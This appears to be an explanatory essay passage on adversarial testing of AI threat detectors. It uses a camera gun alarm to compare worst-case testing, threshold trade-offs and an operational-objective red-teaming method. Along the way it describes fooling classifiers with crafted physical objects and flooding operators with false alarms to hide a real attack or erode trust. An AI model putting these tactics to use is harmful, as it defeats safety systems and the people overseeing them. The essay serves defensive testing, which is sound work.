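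Searching for the worst case can find errors that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a light snowfall with flakes chosen to confuse an image classifier exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

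Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss as:

average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

- x is an ordinary input and y is its correct label.
- x′ is a changed version, and D measures how far it is from x.
- ε is the largest change the test allows.
- f is the model, and L measures how bad its answer is.

A tester can keep this formula and replace the limit on D. For the smuggler, x′ could be any outfit that guards would accept, and L could be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. This gives a worst-case test of a realistic attack, but it is much harder to run because no formula defines which outfits guards would accept.

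The two papers, both co-written by Ian Goodfellow, differ less than they seem to. Neither presents passing a test with tiny input changes as proof of security. A failed test is a good reason to examine the whole system, but it doesn't show that the system will fail. For example, many of the stickers that fooled sign-reading models had no effect on complete cars.

Goodfellow's co-authors on the 2018 paper argued that a model that makes ordinary errors on more of the possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors often matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. For the smuggler, a disguise that works every time is far more useful than a 5% chance of going undetected.

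The choice between an ordinary model and a hardened one also depends on how often attackers are present. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That is far more often than a building's gun alarm is likely to face a disguised gun. But the comparison counts all errors equally. As in Raff and colleagues' equation, the figure would be lower if a successful attack did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

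### The threshold trade-off

The gun alarm's owner can't defend against both the smuggler and the saboteur by moving the threshold. Suppose testers walk past the cameras 100 times with a disguised gun and stage 100 harmless events designed to set off the alarm. The figures are invented, but any detector whose scores for the two groups overlap has the same trade-off.

| Threshold | Disguised guns detected | False alarms from staged events | Accuracy over all 200 |
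|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the smuggler's chance of getting through from 60% to 10%. It also gives the saboteur six times as many false alarms for the same effort. The prankster benefits from the lower threshold too, although a reviewer can still stop the alarm from reaching the police.

The detector is 65% accurate at both 0.3 and 0.7, but the first setting suits the saboteur and the second suits the smuggler, so the accuracy column doesn't show which attacker each setting favors. Accuracy is even less informative on everyday footage. If one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate.

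Counting only one kind of error can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues note that people who defend against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and that the opposite error, flagging harmless programs as malicious, "may be uninteresting". But a saboteur who wants users to uninstall the product would try to cause those false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how many attackers of each kind the owner expects and what each error costs. Suppose the owner expects one disguised gun and 1,000 staged events in a year:

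| Threshold | Expected missed guns | Expected false alarms | Cheapest if a missed gun costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 600 | More than 1,500 times as much as a false alarm |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 300 | Between about 670 and 1,500 times as much |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 100 | Less than about 670 times as much |

If the saboteur stages twice as many events, all the ratios in the last column double, so a higher threshold becomes easier to justify. The calculation leaves out what happens if the saboteur succeeds and the owner switches the alarm off. The alarm then misses every gun, so the last false alarm before the shutdown does far more harm than the first.

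A better option is to separate the two groups, for example with a second sensor that responds to metal, so that the owner could detect more disguised guns without accepting more false alarms. Evtimov and colleagues suggest another signal for video. In their experiments, a physical object designed to fool a model often worked in one frame and failed in the next, so a score that fluctuates between frames may indicate an attack.

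### When one goal helps or spoils another

An attacker who floods operators with false alarms can also help a real attack go unnoticed, even while the detector is still switched on. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes attackers who launch many fake attacks to use up operators' attention while a real attack takes place among them.

The smuggler's objective is now to get through before anyone reviews the alert, so the score may rise above the threshold. Suppose one guard reviews alerts in order and spends two minutes on each. If 30 false alarms arrive just before the smuggler does, the guard won't get to the real alert for an hour. The smuggler needs no disguise, and the owner may still trust the alarm completely.

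Huang and Zhu model feints and real attacks as a random sequence in which both the kind of alert and the time between alerts vary. Their defence periodically highlights selected alerts so that the others don't distract the operator, and it uses data on people's performance to learn which way of highlighting works best. In their numerical case study, this reduced the risk from such attacks. A related paper, *RADAMS* (2021), separates weaknesses that short-term training can fix, such as poor security awareness, from innate ones, such as limited attention. A flood of feints exploits limited attention, so telling guards to be more careful would do little against it.

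Other goals conflict. If a prankster's false alarm leads to an injury, the owner may switch the detector off, which would please the saboteur but stop the prankster from triggering it again. Fan and colleagues call this a self-limiting loop, and give the example of a driver who sees a car misread a stop sign and then keeps overriding the car, even when it is right.

In Fan and colleagues' simulation, attacks did more harm when people readily relied on the AI and when their own judgement was poor. People's accuracy mattered more than the model's. An attacker who uses persuasive wrong answers, as in the team's later experiment, needs people to keep trusting the AI, whereas the saboteur wants them to stop trusting it.

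The order of the attacks matters too. A smuggler who wants to use the same disguise for months should keep away from a saboteur, because the saboteur's false alarms could lead the owner to install a second sensor, but one who needs only a single visit could benefit from the confusion those alarms cause.

### Testing whether the system still does its job

Penetration testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to see whether its weaknesses can be exploited. They usually succeed by gaining access they shouldn't have, such as to an administrator's account. All three of the gun alarm's attackers could succeed without breaking into any computer.

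Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a different measure of success for AI systems. In their 2026 paper, a tester succeeds by finding a realistic way to make the AI behave so that the system fails at something its owner needs it to do. They call that need an operational objective. The method has six steps:

1. Write down the operational objectives in a form that testers can check.
2. Identify which AI behaviour affects each objective.
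3. List the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour.
4. Decide in advance what counts as a failure.
5. Run realistic attacks, repeating them if the results vary.
6. Report the evidence, including how often each attack worked and under what conditions.

A model's mistake counts as a successful attack only if the attacker has a realistic way to cause it and it violates one of the written objectives. This rules out attacks that assume impossible access and errors that the rest of the system corrects. If the AI misbehaves under attack without violating a written objective, Allahbakhsh and colleagues classify the result as "behavioral susceptibility", which is less serious.

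The method can cover all three attackers, but only if the owner writes an objective for each:

| Attacker | Objective the owner would need | Could a one-day test show a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Prankster | An alert never sends police to confront an unarmed person | Yes, if the test includes the people who call the police |
| Smuggler | The alarm reports any gun in view of a camera within five seconds | Yes |
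| Saboteur | People keep using the alarm and checking its alerts, even during weeks of induced false alarms | Probably not |

An owner who writes only "detect guns" would miss the prankster, because a false alarm doesn't stop the system from detecting guns. The saboteur is even harder to account for. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count indirect violations, in which the AI's behaviour contributes to a failure by its users, and these would include false alarms that lead the owner to switch the alarm off. But a one-day test would find only a few dozen false alarms, and the alarm would still be running, so the tester would probably report a susceptibility, which the owner might ignore.

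The paper acknowledges part of this difficulty by noting that a tolerable false-alarm rate in one setting may be unacceptable in another, and by listing measuring manipulated attention and trust as an open problem. It applies the method only to an invented example, so it doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

The definition also excludes attacks that bypass the AI. A smuggler who uses a door without a camera defeats the purpose of the alarm without influencing the AI. The proposal is meant to extend ordinary security testing, not replace it, so the owner would still need someone to check the doors.

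### What to measure for each goal

If the attacker is a prankster, the defender should measure how often a staged false alarm leads to a harmful response. Fooling the detector is only the first step. At Kenwood High, armed officers came even though staff had cancelled the alert. A test should therefore record both how often attempts fool the detector and how often the response continues after someone cancels the alert. The police should take part in the test so that nobody gets hurt.

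To test a detector against a smuggler, testers should carry out complete visits with the detector set to the threshold its owner uses. They should be free to choose any disguise, bag or entrance, and to return after a failed attempt. The main result is the share of visits in which nobody stops the gun. The test should also record how long each alert takes to reach a guard, since a late alert may be as useless as none.

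A perfect score on a small number of tests can be misleading. If the alarm detects the gun on all 30 test visits, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence would require about 300 visits without a miss.

To prepare for a saboteur, the defender needs to know how many false alarms an outsider can cause in a day, how much staff time they take, and whether one person could cause them all without being identified. The test also has to run for weeks, long enough for people's habits to change. During that time, testers can occasionally carry a staged gun past the cameras and record whether the guards still respond, how long they take, and whether anyone has raised the threshold or muted the alerts.
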